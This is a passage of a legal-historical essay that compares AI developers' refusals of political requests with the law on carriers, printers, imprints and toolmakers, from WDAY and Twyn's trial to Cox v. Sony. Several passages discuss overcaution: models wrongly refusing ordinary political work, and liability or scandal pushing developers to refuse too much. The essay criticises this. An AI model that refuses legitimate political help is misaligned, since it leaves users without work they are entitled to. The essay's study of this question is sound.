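Broadcasting offers the clearest example of a duty to serve exchanged for protection from liability. Under section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that gives airtime to one candidate must offer equal opportunities to the others and has "no power of censorship" over what they say. An early version of the bill would have deemed such a station a common carrier. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959) arose after A. C. Townley, a Senate candidate, used his airtime on a North Dakota station to accuse his opponents and a farmers' organisation of plotting to set up a "Communist Farmers Union Soviet". The organisation sued both Townley and the station.

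All nine justices agreed that the station could not have cut the accusation. Five held that the station was immune, because it would be "unconscionable" to punish a broadcaster for doing what a statute required. The four dissenters thought that only Congress could override the state's libel law and that it had not done so.

The telephone company in *Anderson* escaped liability because it took no part in the message, and the station in *WDAY* because it had no choice about carrying it. Neither reason currently applies to an AI developer, because its model writes the text and the developer is generally free to refuse requests. So the carrier cases don't support a developer that wants to choose its political customers and also avoid responsibility for what its model writes for them.

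If a law forced developers to write any lawful political text, they could use the reasoning in *WDAY* to argue for immunity. The station's immunity still left the farmers' organisation able to sue Townley, and Anderson could sue Jackson, because each accuser had chosen his own words. But if a model adds a false accusation that the user did not request and did not realise was false, immunity for the developer may leave the victim with nobody to sue except that user.

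In the other half of the *WDAY* opinion, which is more useful for a refusal policy, the Court explained why a station should not decide which parts of a candidate's speech are libellous. Libel is hard to recognise, especially during a campaign. A station that feared a lawsuit would cut anything "faintly objectionable", and one with political preferences could use libel as a pretext. No court could correct the mistake before the vote. A model that screens campaign leaflets for misleading claims faces the same difficulty, and its user may have no one to appeal to. The harm is smaller, because a candidate whose request fails can still write the leaflet herself, whereas Townley could not have built his own television station.

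The Court also considered whether stations could turn away all candidates, as Section 315 allowed. This would have kept a station safe and perfectly even-handed, but the justices did not accept it as a solution because it would have driven political discussion off the air. A blanket ban on political requests would likewise keep an AI developer safe and even-handed, but it would stop users from discussing politics with its models.

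### Proposals to make models carriers

Vrypan's proposal starts from the telephone network. A developer could charge what it liked for access to its model, but customers could use the outputs for any lawful purpose. The proposal is mainly aimed at bans on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Taken literally, it would also stop OpenAI from forbidding a campaign to send out texts that its model had written. It would not obviously require the model to write them, because it would limit the developer's terms of use without dictating which outputs the developer must supply, as a ban on refusals would.

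Ramzanali and Rajan are concerned with a different customer, the company that builds a product on someone else's model. The start-up Windsurf sold a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice before cutting off its direct access to some Claude models. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bill, modelled on the Communications Act, would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in matters such as price, speed and access. In a Brookings commentary, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the same case and cite the rules for railroads, telegraphs and telephones as precedents.

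Neither proposal discusses political opinions, and the argument for protecting competitors does not easily extend to them. A developer that sells both a model and a coding tool profits when a rival coding tool fails, but it has no comparable stake in whether a city adopts a rent cap. The worry about political refusals is that a company could influence public debate, perhaps without meaning to, and the Windsurf affair is not evidence of that.

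The draft bill might still unintentionally prohibit some political discrimination. If a developer served a firm that sells leaflet-writing software to Democrats but cut off one that sells it to Republicans, the second firm could probably complain, because the two look similarly situated. It could not complain if the developer cut off both. The developer could also refuse to serve a fake grassroots campaign, because the bill lets developers act against deceptive activity.

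A duty of political neutrality would also be much harder to enforce. An inspector can measure whether two software companies get the same speed at the same price, and a telephone line carries both candidates equally well whatever the company thinks of them. But a model could accept every request and still write one candidate a rousing speech and her opponent a dull one. Because quality varies from one answer to the next, the opponent might never know. One clause of the draft bill avoids this problem by requiring developers to publish their policies on denying service. A similar rule would benefit political users without forcing developers to write anything for them.

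### Who writes the message

The main objection to treating a model as a carrier is that a carrier delivers the customer's message while a model composes one. In his *Anderson* concurrence, Gabrielli noted that the telephone company and the Postal Service are "in no way involved in preparing or processing the message itself", whereas a model does both. Even a telegraph company could lose a carrier's protection by writing the message. The Wisconsin Supreme Court described a Canadian case, *Dominion Telegraph Co. v. Silver*, in which the company had gathered a news item, written it up and sent it over its own wires. The judges saw that liability for that libel could not rest on transmission alone, because the company had also composed the item.

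This objection is very strong against immunity and weaker against a duty to serve. Holt's smith did skilled work to a customer's order and carried nothing, yet Holt thought he owed that work to any traveller who could pay. So a developer does not escape such a duty merely because its model does skilled work. The better reply is that a horseshoe expresses no opinion, so forcing someone to write in favour of a candidate is a more serious imposition than forcing him to shoe her horse. The US Constitution may forbid forcing him to write.

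Users often supply the content themselves, although the objection also assumes that the model always does. A tenant who has written a leaflet against the mayor may want a model to translate it into Spanish or correct the spelling. She has already chosen the claims, the order and the tone. If the model declines because the leaflet is political, she is in much the same position as a subscriber whose telephone company has cut her off for her views.

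Translation involves more choice than telegraphy. Each letter has one correct Morse code, but a translator may have several words for "immigrant", some of them politically loaded. Still, anyone who reads both languages can compare the Spanish leaflet with the English one and see what the model changed. That suggests a rough test of whether someone can judge the result just by comparing it with what the user supplied. Translations and spelling checks mostly pass, but a speech written from a candidate's name and party fails because the model has chosen the arguments. A speech that expands the user's ten bullet points falls in between, so the reasons carriers seldom answer for a message partly apply to it.

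The test sorts requests by how much the model contributes, so it can class parts of the same job differently. If a campaign writes a dozen text messages and asks the model to translate them into Vietnamese, the model is acting much like a carrier, however many voters receive them. If the campaign hands over files on 5,000 voters and asks for a message to suit each person, the model is deciding what to say to each voter.

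A user might also paste in 200 comments from invented residents and ask only for a translation. This is carriage by the test above, but carriers have never had to carry everything. A Louisiana statute, *Duty to transmit messages*, covers only communications "not contrary to law or public policy". Reid cites a 1949 case in which a court distinguished between refusing a telephone to people "of bad character" and refusing one that would be used for criminal purposes. By analogy, a model could decline to translate the comments if the user has revealed that the residents do not exist, but not because he seems like someone who might invent them. The "public policy" exception should be applied carefully, because a company could use it against almost any unpopular cause. The model should translate the tenant's leaflet even if it is unfair to the mayor.

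## Printers, who worked for hire and were punished for others' words

A telegraph company was seldom held responsible for what a customer's telegram said. Printers were also paid to reproduce customers' words, but English and colonial governments long treated them as their customers' accomplices. Unlike a carrier, a printer could refuse a job, which made it easier to blame him for accepting one.

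### From licences to libel trials

Until the end of the seventeenth century, the English Crown tried to stop objectionable books before anyone printed them. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes the last version of that system, which drew on a Star Chamber decree of 1637. Under the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, a printer needed an official's approval for a new book and had to register it with the Stationers' Company, the London guild that dominated the book trade. The Act also made printers put their names on their work and identify the author if the licenser asked. A printer who disobeyed lost the books, and officials could disable his press.

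Parliament let the Act lapse in 1695, mostly for commercial reasons. According to Deazley, the House of Commons complained mainly about the guild's monopoly and the restraint on trade, and noted that the courts could punish seditious writers without the Act. The philosopher John Locke, who lobbied against the Act, also objected to censorship. Free Speech History's *1695* quotes his view that a man should have "liberty to print whatever he would speak", and should answer for print as he does for speech.

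With licensing gone, governments turned to the crime of seditious libel. According to an essay from the publisher Gale, the crime came to cover virtually any written criticism of the monarch or the government, and the penalties included heavy fines and indefinite imprisonment. A printer in 1660s London could ask an official whether a book was acceptable, but a printer in 1730 had to guess what a court would later punish, so a cautious one turned down more than the law required.

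China's rules for public chatbots resemble the older system, because developers must register their services with regulators and keep answers within official content standards. A developer in the United States or Britain is closer to a printer in 1730.

### Why governments pursued the printer

Early one morning in October 1663, men working for Roger L'Estrange, the king's surveyor of the press, stood behind John Twyn's house in London and listened to his presses running. *An Exact Narrative of the Trial and Condemnation of John Twin* (1664), the official account, reports that they knocked for about half an hour before sending for a smith to force the door. Inside they found half-dismantled type and still-wet sheets of a tract arguing that if a king had shed innocent blood, God's law required the people to put him to death.

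Prosecutors charged Twyn with high treason. *John Twyn* (Keymer and Qiao, 2024) explains that proof of printing was normally enough to convict a printer, but the old treason statute required intent, so much of the trial concerned whether Twyn had understood the text. Twyn insisted he had never read a line. His apprentice testified that Twyn had set some of the type himself, and witnesses recalled him calling the tract "mettlesome stuff". The chief justice, Sir Robert Hyde, replied that nobody could set a text without reading it. The jury, half of them printers and booksellers, convicted Twyn after about half an hour, and the Crown executed him four days later.

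The government had failed to find the author. Hyde told Twyn that naming the author was the best amends he could make, and that he could expect no mercy otherwise, but Twyn never named him. L'Estrange also had a wider strategy of breaking up the network of dissident printers and booksellers. He believed that this "would do the work alone". An author needed only a pen and somewhere to hide, whereas a printer had heavy equipment, apprentices and a known address.

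Two days after Twyn's trial, the same court tried a bookseller, Thomas Brewster, for sedition. He had helped publish the last speeches of men the Crown had executed for killing Charles I. Brewster protested that booksellers "do not use to read what they sell" and that he had merely followed his trade. Hyde answered that a lawyer may argue a client's case against the king but may not speak sedition in doing so, and that the same went for printers. The comparison is better than Hyde's use of it. Most legal systems let lawyers argue for people they think are wrong, and restrict only how they argue. But in 1664 the restrictions on printers covered almost anything that might turn readers against the king.

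John Peter Zenger, a printer in colonial New York, was luckier. New York Courts' *Crown v. John Peter Zenger, 1735* recounts how opponents of Governor William Cosby started the *New-York Weekly Journal* after he dismissed the colony's chief judge. The lawyer James Alexander edited the paper and, according to *Zenger's Case (1735)*, probably wrote the articles that led to the prosecution. Cosby pursued Zenger instead, perhaps assuming that the paper could not appear without him. Two grand juries refused to indict Zenger, so the attorney general used a procedure that bypassed them. Zenger spent more than eight months in jail because he could not afford bail, while his wife Anna and his apprentices kept printing the paper, missing only one issue.

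Zenger was charged with seditious libel for printing articles that reported, among other things, that New Yorkers thought their "liberties and properties are precarious". *A Brief Narrative of the Case and Trial of John Peter Zenger* (1736) records that his lawyer, Andrew Hamilton, admitted the printing at once and argued that a true complaint could not be a libel. The prosecutor replied that truth made the crime worse. The judge told the jurors to decide only whether Zenger had published the papers, which Hamilton had already admitted. They acquitted him anyway, and the verdict changed opinion more than the law.

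Hamilton reminded the court of Brewster's case. Brewster had printed that subjects might resist a king by force, and in 1664 Hyde thought it merciful not to try him for his life. In 1710 Parliament punished the clergyman Henry Sacheverell for preaching that such resistance was unlawful. A printer who refused only dangerous political opinions would have had to reverse his rule within fifty years. If a developer has its model refuse "extreme" political arguments, it may also have to reverse its judgment of which ones are extreme.

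Developers are as easy to find as printers were, and there are fewer of them. If the law held them responsible for their users' politics, a government could suppress an argument by frightening a handful of companies. The usual reply is that the law should pursue the user instead. That works better now than it did against Twyn's customer, because most users of commercial models have accounts, but it works badly against an influence operation run from abroad.

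### What Franklin printed and what he refused

In 1722 the sixteen-year-old Benjamin Franklin, in *Letter to the Editor on Freedom of Speech*, passed on a London essay attacking rulers who silenced their critics. Nine years later he had a press in Philadelphia, and his customers were complaining about what he printed. He answered them in his newspaper with an "Apology for Printers", "apology" being an old word for a defence.

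Franklin thought that a smith or a carpenter could work for people of every persuasion without offending any of them, but that most of what a printer produced promoted one opinion or opposed another. Printers, he wrote, believe that "both Sides ought equally to have the Advantage of being heard", so they cheerfully serve all writers who pay well. He argued that readers should not assume a printer approves of what he prints, or demand that he print only what he approves. If every printer printed only what he approved, people would have nothing to read except the opinions of printers.

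This is still one of the best arguments for the tool-neutrality view, and it is stronger when there are fewer printers. When Zenger began printing the *Journal*, the colony's other newspaper came from the official printer and supported Governor Cosby. If Zenger had refused to print anything he disagreed with, Cosby's opponents might have had no newspaper.

But Franklin, who served every side, turned down some of what each side brought him. Later in the essay he says he has always refused work that might encourage vice, or do "real Injury to any Person", however much the customer offered. He had also angered "large Bodies of Men" by refusing their "Party or Personal Reflections", meaning attacks on opponents.

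That is a sensible structure for a refusal policy, but Franklin's own rules were less neutral than they look. A ban on personal attacks applies equally to everyone, but a challenger usually needs to attack more than an incumbent does. Franklin also boasted that he had printed less that offended "Church or State" than any other printer in the province. He had good reason to be careful because he had a business to protect, and his caution favoured people already in power.

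An advertisement for a ship bound for Barbados prompted the essay. The notice ended, "No Sea Hens nor Black Gowns will be admitted on any Terms." Black gowns meant Anglican clergy, and a sea hen is a noisy seabird. Several readers accused Franklin of malice against religion and promised to take their business elsewhere. He pleaded that he had printed the notice in a hurry and had never seen the word "Sea-Hens" before. He conceded that it would have been better to refuse, but said he had earned five shillings by it and none of the angry readers would have paid him that much not to print it.

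Franklin also complained that he got no credit for his refusals, because the public never saw what he had turned away. AI developers have this problem too, but they also hear mostly about the offensive things their models write and less about the requests their models wrongly refuse, though both mistakes matter. An offensive answer may be in the news by evening, whereas the tenant who could not get help with her leaflet is unlikely to make the news.

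### Making copies and spreading them

Nearly sixty years later, Franklin gave a different account of his policy in his *Autobiography*. In the passage reprinted as *Benjamin Franklin on Journalistic Ethics*, he says that people who wanted him to publish personal abuse in his newspaper used to argue that it was like a stage-coach, in which anyone who paid had a right to a place. He would offer to print the piece separately and let the author have as many copies as he liked to hand out himself. But Franklin told them he would not "spread his detraction", and that he owed his subscribers something useful or entertaining rather than other people's quarrels.

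The two accounts do not quite agree, since in 1731 Franklin claimed to refuse such work altogether, but the later distinction is still useful. A chatbot that drafts a leaflet and gives it to the user does roughly what Franklin offered to do, while a model that posts the text from a campaign's accounts, or talks to voters on the campaign's website, does what he declined to do. OpenAI's ban on chatbots for voters fits this distinction, but its ban on producing campaign emails does not, at least where a person sends them.

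Franklin's customer had to carry his libels around Philadelphia himself. Someone with a mailing list can now reach 10,000 people with one click, so leaving distribution to the user no longer limits the harm very much. Its remaining benefit is that a person reads the text and decides to send it, but this benefit can be lost even when the model sends nothing. If a campaign asks for 5,000 different texts, each fitted to one voter, probably nobody will read them all first, so the campaign will send messages it has not really approved.

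Franklin's point about subscribers applies when a business builds a model into a product with another purpose. People who consult a bank's chatbot have not asked for a campaign message, so the bank may sensibly keep politics out of it. That reason does not justify a developer in refusing a user who has asked for one. Franklin's distinction also would not excuse a model for writing 200 comments from invented residents and leaving the user to submit them, because the comments are already deceptive when the model writes them.

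### Printers who feared the law

A printer who fears a court as well as his customers has more reason to refuse work, and this collateral censorship may extend to a good deal that no court would punish. Suppose a printer earns a fee *f* for a job and thinks there is a probability *p* that it will bring him a penalty *L*. He expects to lose money whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *f*. The text's value to its author and readers doesn't affect this calculation, because the printer gets none of it beyond his fee. An author may take a risk for an argument he believes in, but the printer has no such reason to take it.

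James Joyce met this problem with *Dubliners*, his book of stories. The London publisher Grant Richards accepted it in 1906, but his printer refused to set one story, "Two Gallants", and marked passages in others. English law could hold the printer of an indecent book responsible along with its publisher. Richards asked Joyce for cuts, then withdrew. A Dublin firm, Maunsel, later accepted the book, but its manager worried about passages that named real businesses and about a rude passage on the late King Edward VII in "Ivy Day in the Committee Room", a story about canvassers in a city election. In 1912 the firm's printer, John Falconer, refused to hand over the finished sheets and destroyed the edition of about a thousand copies.

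Richards published *Dubliners* in 1914, with few changes, and nobody prosecuted him or his printer. The delay shows how long an intermediary's caution can keep a lawful book from its readers, though the earlier fears may still have been reasonable, because prosecutors' tastes can change in eight years. Falconer's case is less clear, since he seems to have disliked the book as well as the risk. A printer who refuses a book because he dislikes it is using his own judgment, and changing the law of liability would not stop him.

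In *Smith v. California*, the case of the Los Angeles bookseller, the US Supreme Court worried that sellers would stock only what they had time to read. But it said that prosecutors did not need a witness who had seen the bookseller reading the obscene book, and could infer his knowledge from the circumstances. Brewster would probably still have been in trouble, because he had told his staff not to display the regicides' speeches on the stall, which suggests he knew what was in them.

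AI developers have largely solved the problem of finding time to read every request, because software can scan them all. But scanning a leaflet does not reveal whether its accusations are true, such as a claim that a mayor gave a contract to her brother. A developer liable for every false accusation would have its model refuse those it could not check, including many true ones. The developer earns only a tiny part of a subscription fee from each leaflet, so even a remote chance of a lawsuit could outweigh that income.

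OpenAI's stated reason for limiting campaign messages is caution about a new technology, not liability, so the limit is not clearly collateral censorship. But a company that fears a scandal seems to have a similar incentive to refuse as one that fears a fine. Protecting companies from liability would then remove only part of their incentive to refuse too much.

### The modern rule for contract printers

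Modern law has mostly stopped punishing printers for texts they knew nothing about. The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained why in *Maynard v. Port Publications, Inc* (Callow, 1980). Port published some newspapers of its own and printed others for a fee, including a Madison paper called *Take Over*. One issue of *Take Over* carried a picture of Julie Maynard's face on a naked woman's body, beside an article that she said defamed her. *Take Over* delivered its finished pages as photographic negatives, and Port made printing plates from them without reading them.

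The court held that a contract printer had no duty to inspect what it printed, and was liable only if it knew of the libel or had reason to know. Printers who had to check every page would become censors, and their prices would rise. Small newspapers, especially controversial ones, might then be unable to find a printer. The court also gave weight to a change in technology. Earlier printers, including Twyn, saw the words while setting type, but Port's machines could print 20,000 copies of a 32-page paper in an hour without anyone reading it.

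Maynard argued that Port had made itself an editor by twice refusing to print nude photographs for *Take Over*, one of them showing Madison's mayor and police chief. The court disagreed, because Port had only been trying to obey the obscenity laws. The ruling helps a developer that refuses a few plainly unlawful requests, since refusing some work should not make it answerable for the rest. It helps much less if the developer has trained its model to judge the fairness of every political argument.

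Luciano, a New York judge, dismissed a similar claim in 1984 against Merlin Printing, which printed a weekly newspaper from handwritten or typewritten copy. In Britain, section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to anyone who took reasonable care, had no reason to believe that he was helping to publish a libel, and was not the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher. An editor is someone responsible for the content or for the decision to publish it. A firm that only prints the material has none of these three roles.

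Neither the Wisconsin rule nor the British one would protect a printer who did what Franklin offered to do for the libeller. The printer would know what he was printing, even if someone else handed out the copies.

A rule that bases liability on knowledge also rewards printers for not looking at what they print. A developer that examined political requests closely might learn enough to become liable, while a careless rival would stay ignorant and avoid liability. The British requirement of reasonable care reduces this incentive, but it leaves printers less sure how much checking is enough.

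### A finished text and a one-line order

These protections are meant for printers who receive a finished text. If *Take Over* had sent Port one line asking for something nasty about Julie Maynard, and Port's staff had written the article, nobody would have called Port a contract printer. A user who gives a model only a candidate's name and asks for a speech is likewise asking it to do the writing.

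The analogy is imperfect even for a finished text. A model has to process every word of a leaflet to correct its spelling, so mechanically it is closer to Twyn setting type than to Port copying negatives. Whether the developer therefore "knows" what the leaflet contains depends on how one regards the model. If it is a machine, the developer is as ignorant as Port was. If it is more like an employee, Hyde's response to Brewster is relevant, because Hyde would not let a master plead ignorance of proofs his servants had fetched for him.

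The first answer seems better for liability. If the law treated a developer as knowing the contents of every conversation, the developer would be in the position of the Los Angeles bookseller, responsible for more material than anyone could read. But the model's processing matters to a refusal policy. If a user writes that the accusation in his leaflet is invented, the model can recognize the admission and decline, which Port's camera could not have done.

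Franklin's defence that a printer does not endorse what he prints still applies when a customer asks a model to write a text instead of supplying a finished one. Writing speeches for rival candidates is as good a sign of indifference as printing them. But the defence that someone else chose the words weakens as the model supplies more of the argument. A developer can reasonably disown the opinion in a user's speech while accepting some responsibility for a statistic that its model made up.

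### Signing instead of refusing

The law has also required imprints, which leave the printer free to do the job. An imprint is a legally required statement of who printed or promoted political material. The 1662 Act contained an early version, and Parliament revived the idea in the Unlawful Societies Act 1799, when ministers feared radical clubs inspired by the French Revolution. Printers had to put their names and addresses on their papers and keep a copy of each one for six months, marked with the customer's name, in case a magistrate asked to see it.

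British election law still requires printed campaign material to carry an imprint naming the printer, the promoter and anyone on whose behalf it is published. The Elections Act 2022 extended imprints to digital material from November 2023, but a digital imprint names only the promoter and anyone on whose behalf the material is published. The digital rule covers paid political advertisements from anyone and unpaid election material from parties, candidates and certain other campaigners, so an ordinary resident's unpaid post needs no imprint. The imprint duty began three and a half centuries ago as a way to catch printers, and it now serves mainly to let voters find out who is addressing them.

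This suggests an alternative to refusal for AI developers. A model asked for a British candidate's leaflet could write it, leave a space for the imprint and tell the user that the law requires one. The 5,000 campaign texts could go out with the campaign's name on every message. A dishonest user could still delete the imprint or invent a sponsor, so imprints do more to keep honest campaigns accountable than to catch influence operations. Unlike a label saying that AI made the material, an imprint identifies who is trying to persuade the voter.

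The main objection is that some people have good reasons not to sign. Los Angeles fined a man ten dollars for distributing handbills without the names that a city ordinance required. The handbills urged a boycott of shops that sold goods from firms accused of refusing equal employment to racial minorities. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Talley v. California* (1960), noting that the old English licensing laws had exposed the names of printers and authors to discourage criticism of the government. A printer who was identified could be put on trial, as Twyn was.

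The Court went further in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which did concern a vote. Margaret McIntyre had written leaflets against a local school tax, paid a printer for extra copies, and left her name off some of them. Ohio fined her 100 dollars. The Court held that the state could punish fraud directly but could not try to prevent it by requiring every pamphleteer to give a name. It has been more tolerant of rules for large spenders, and in 2010 it upheld a requirement that sponsors of certain television advertisements identify themselves. A developer that wanted to respect both anonymity and disclosure could expect organised campaigns to sign their messages, while still helping a single resident who prefers not to.

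McIntyre signed the leaflets that didn't carry her name "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had worked almost alone. Anthropic's rule against misleading people about how widely a view is held should allow that plural, though a strict reading could forbid it. She claimed no particular number of supporters and invented no one. Two hundred comments under made-up names, however, would mislead a council into thinking that 200 people had written to it. A model should help with her leaflet, with or without her name, and decline to write the comments.

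## Toolmakers, and when a supplier answers for a customer's use

A printer handles every text he prints, while the firm that sold him the press sees none of them, and the law has treated the firm more leniently. The rules on supplying tools that others misuse give the tool-neutrality view its strongest legal support, because a supplier can escape liability even when it knows that some customers will do wrong.

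### The video recorder and the file-sharing program

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because some owners used it to copy the studios' programmes from television. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Sony. It borrowed a rule from patent law that protects the seller of a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product with lawful uses, when a buyer uses it to infringe a patent. Sony could sell its recorders if they were "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court found that they were, because recording a programme to watch later was fair use and many copyright owners didn't object to it anyway. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, testified that home recording was "a real service to families".

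The Court was more concerned with everyone else who wanted a recorder than with Sony. The two studios accounted for well under a tenth of television programming, and a ruling in their favour would have affected the makers and viewers of all the rest. A developer that bans political requests because a few users run influence operations similarly affects honest users. But a refusal can be more selective than a ban on selling recorders, because a model can decline one request and carry out the next. The argument from *Sony* is therefore strongest when the supplier cannot separate good uses from bad ones.

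A supplier can also lose its protection through its own conduct. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that result, and that a jury could find that the two companies had done so. According to the opinion, a statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted, but the Court did not base its decision on that figure.

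Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. In one proposed advertisement, StreamCast warned that Napster would soon charge a fee, if the courts didn't shut it down first, and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" Both companies also helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films. Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as people used their software more. The Court treated the missing filters and the advertising income as supporting evidence, but neither would have been enough alone.

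### Knowing about a wrong and taking part in it

The Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh* describes a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued social media companies for aiding and abetting terrorism because ISIS supporters had used their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and thought that failing to stop ISIS from using a general service did not meet that standard.

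The companies' algorithms had recommended some ISIS posts, but they sorted everyone's posts the same way. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Social Media Companies* (2023) quotes the Court's remark that the algorithms "appear agnostic to the nature of the content".

A mail-order pharmacy in an older case, *Direct Sales*, did take part. According to the official summary (syllabus) of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this one bought at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts, pressed him to buy and carried on after law enforcement warned it.

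Mexico similarly accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding dealers who supplied drug cartels. But the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, and Mexico did not name the rogue dealers or show that the manufacturers knew who they were. The Court unanimously dismissed the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan as writing that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law.

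The most recent decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), protects suppliers even more, at least in copyright. Over about two years, a company working for record labels sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, but it cut off only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The Supreme Court threw out that verdict in March 2026.

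Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that a customer will infringe is not enough. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringements (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

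Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas's rule too generous. Under it, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who explained that a rival had cut him off for years of piracy. She would also have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted its users. The common law sometimes infers intent from knowledge, so someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody may count as having meant to help. On this reasoning Cox was still not liable, because each notice identified a connection rather than a person, and the infringer could have been anyone in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

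### Five factors and three requests

None of these disputes concerned political persuasion. *Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* are copyright cases, *Taamneh* turned on a terrorism statute, and *Smith & Wesson* on a statute that shields gun manufacturers. They do not settle when a developer is liable for a campaign message. In some places it may not even be unlawful to send a council comments from invented residents, and then there would be no legal wrong for a supplier to assist. But the facts that the judges considered relevant are worth borrowing. A supplier seems more responsible if:

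- its product has few lawful uses;
- it knows of a specific wrong, beyond the general risk of misuse;
- it wants the wrong to succeed;
- it stays involved while the customer uses the product;
- it tailors what it supplies to the wrongful use.

Thomas's test treats the last factor as a matter of lawful uses, but a general product can have many lawful uses and still produce something made for one customer's fraud.

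Request 1, the candidate's speech, is an easy case. The developer stays closely involved and the model tailors its work to the customer, but neither fact matters because there is no wrongdoing to assist.

The number of signed campaign texts in request 3 isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because a campaign with 5,000 voters on its list has an ordinary use for 5,000 texts. In *Direct Sales* the quantity was incriminating because no honest small-town doctor could have used so much morphine. OpenAI's limit on scaled messaging therefore needs some other justification. Tailoring each text to a voter doesn't adapt it to a wrongful use either. The answer would change if the campaign asked the model to give its opponent's supporters a false polling date.

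Request 4, for 200 comments from invented residents, is closer to the morphine. Few honest customers need 200 first-person comments from different people, though a researcher testing software that detects fakes might. That explanation no longer applies if the user says the comments are going to the council. The model also gives each resident a different grievance and style, which stops a councillor from noticing that the comments have a single source.

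The Court in *Sony* distinguished the case from one in 1911, when it had held a film company, Kalem, liable for an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur*. Kalem had "supplied the work itself", whereas Sony supplied a machine and its customers found the programmes. A model that writes the comments looks more like Kalem, although Kalem chose the story and advertised the film, while the model writes what a user asks for.

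A developer would probably still escape liability for the comments under a test like Thomas's, because its model has many lawful uses and the developer does not want the council deceived. The majority counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement, and a developer's usage policy and account bans would presumably help in the same way.

Even so, the toolmaker cases cannot show that the model should write the comments. They are about when a supplier is liable for a customer's wrong, and none requires a supplier to sell. According to the *Smith & Wesson* syllabus, "responsible manufacturers might well impose constraints" on their distribution chains, even though failing to do so rarely makes them accomplices. So the cases support the tool-neutrality view's claim that users are responsible for misuse, but give little support to its claim that the model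 should not refuse.

### Whether automated reading is knowledge

Sony never learned what its customers recorded. Grokster had no central server, so it couldn't tell when someone copied a particular file. A model that runs on its developer's computers, by contrast, processes the whole request before it writes anything. If the user says he will submit 200 comments under invented names, the request contains information Cox never had, because it reveals the plan in advance and comes from the account of the person who will carry it out.

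The developer still may not know about the plan, since perhaps nobody at the company has seen the conversation. None of these decisions settles whether a model's reading of a request counts as the developer's knowledge. *Taamneh* can support either answer. The platforms' algorithms processed ISIS posts without making the companies culpable, which suggests that automated processing is not knowledge. But the Court relied on the fact that the algorithms treated all content alike, whereas a model's output depends on what the request means. A developer also can't plausibly claim that a machine is unable to recognise a fake grassroots campaign if it has trained its model to do so.

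In *Cox*, software detected the infringements and thousands of notices arrived every day, yet Sotomayor still treated Cox as knowing which connections were involved. The information had reached the company in a form it could act on. This suggests, by analogy, that a developer should count as knowing what is in a conversation once a filter has flagged the account and the flag has reached the staff who handle abuse, but not merely because the model has processed the conversation.

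That rule would tempt developers not to build filters, much as the rule for contract printers rewards those who don't check what they print. *Grokster* reduces the temptation slightly, because a missing filter can strengthen other evidence of a bad purpose.

A refusal policy can avoid most of this difficulty, because a model can respond to a stated purpose without anyone deciding whether it "knows" in the legal sense. Sotomayor's example of the gun suggests that the model should decline when the request makes the deception certain or nearly so. That threshold would cover the user who explains his plan for 200 fake comments, but not someone who wants a single comment from "a worried parent on Mill Road."

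Users can stay below this threshold by keeping quiet, so developers still need account enforcement to catch them. The Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that banks may know more about their customers than social media platforms know about their users, and so might be liable where Twitter was not. A developer that examines an account's history is more like a bank in this respect.

### The word processor

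The word processor is the most appealing comparison for the tool-neutrality view, because nobody wants one that blocks users from typing a manifesto. This can't be only because the program doesn't understand the text. Many word processors now include a language model that could probably recognise a manifesto. If the program blocked the typing because it classified the argument as extreme, its users would be furious, and its ability to understand the text would only make the interference worse.

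People object to such a program because the words are the writer's own, and a person should be able to write down a political opinion without a software company's permission. This is a good argument against refusing merely because a model can understand a text. It applies to a tenant who wants a model to correct the spelling in her own leaflet.

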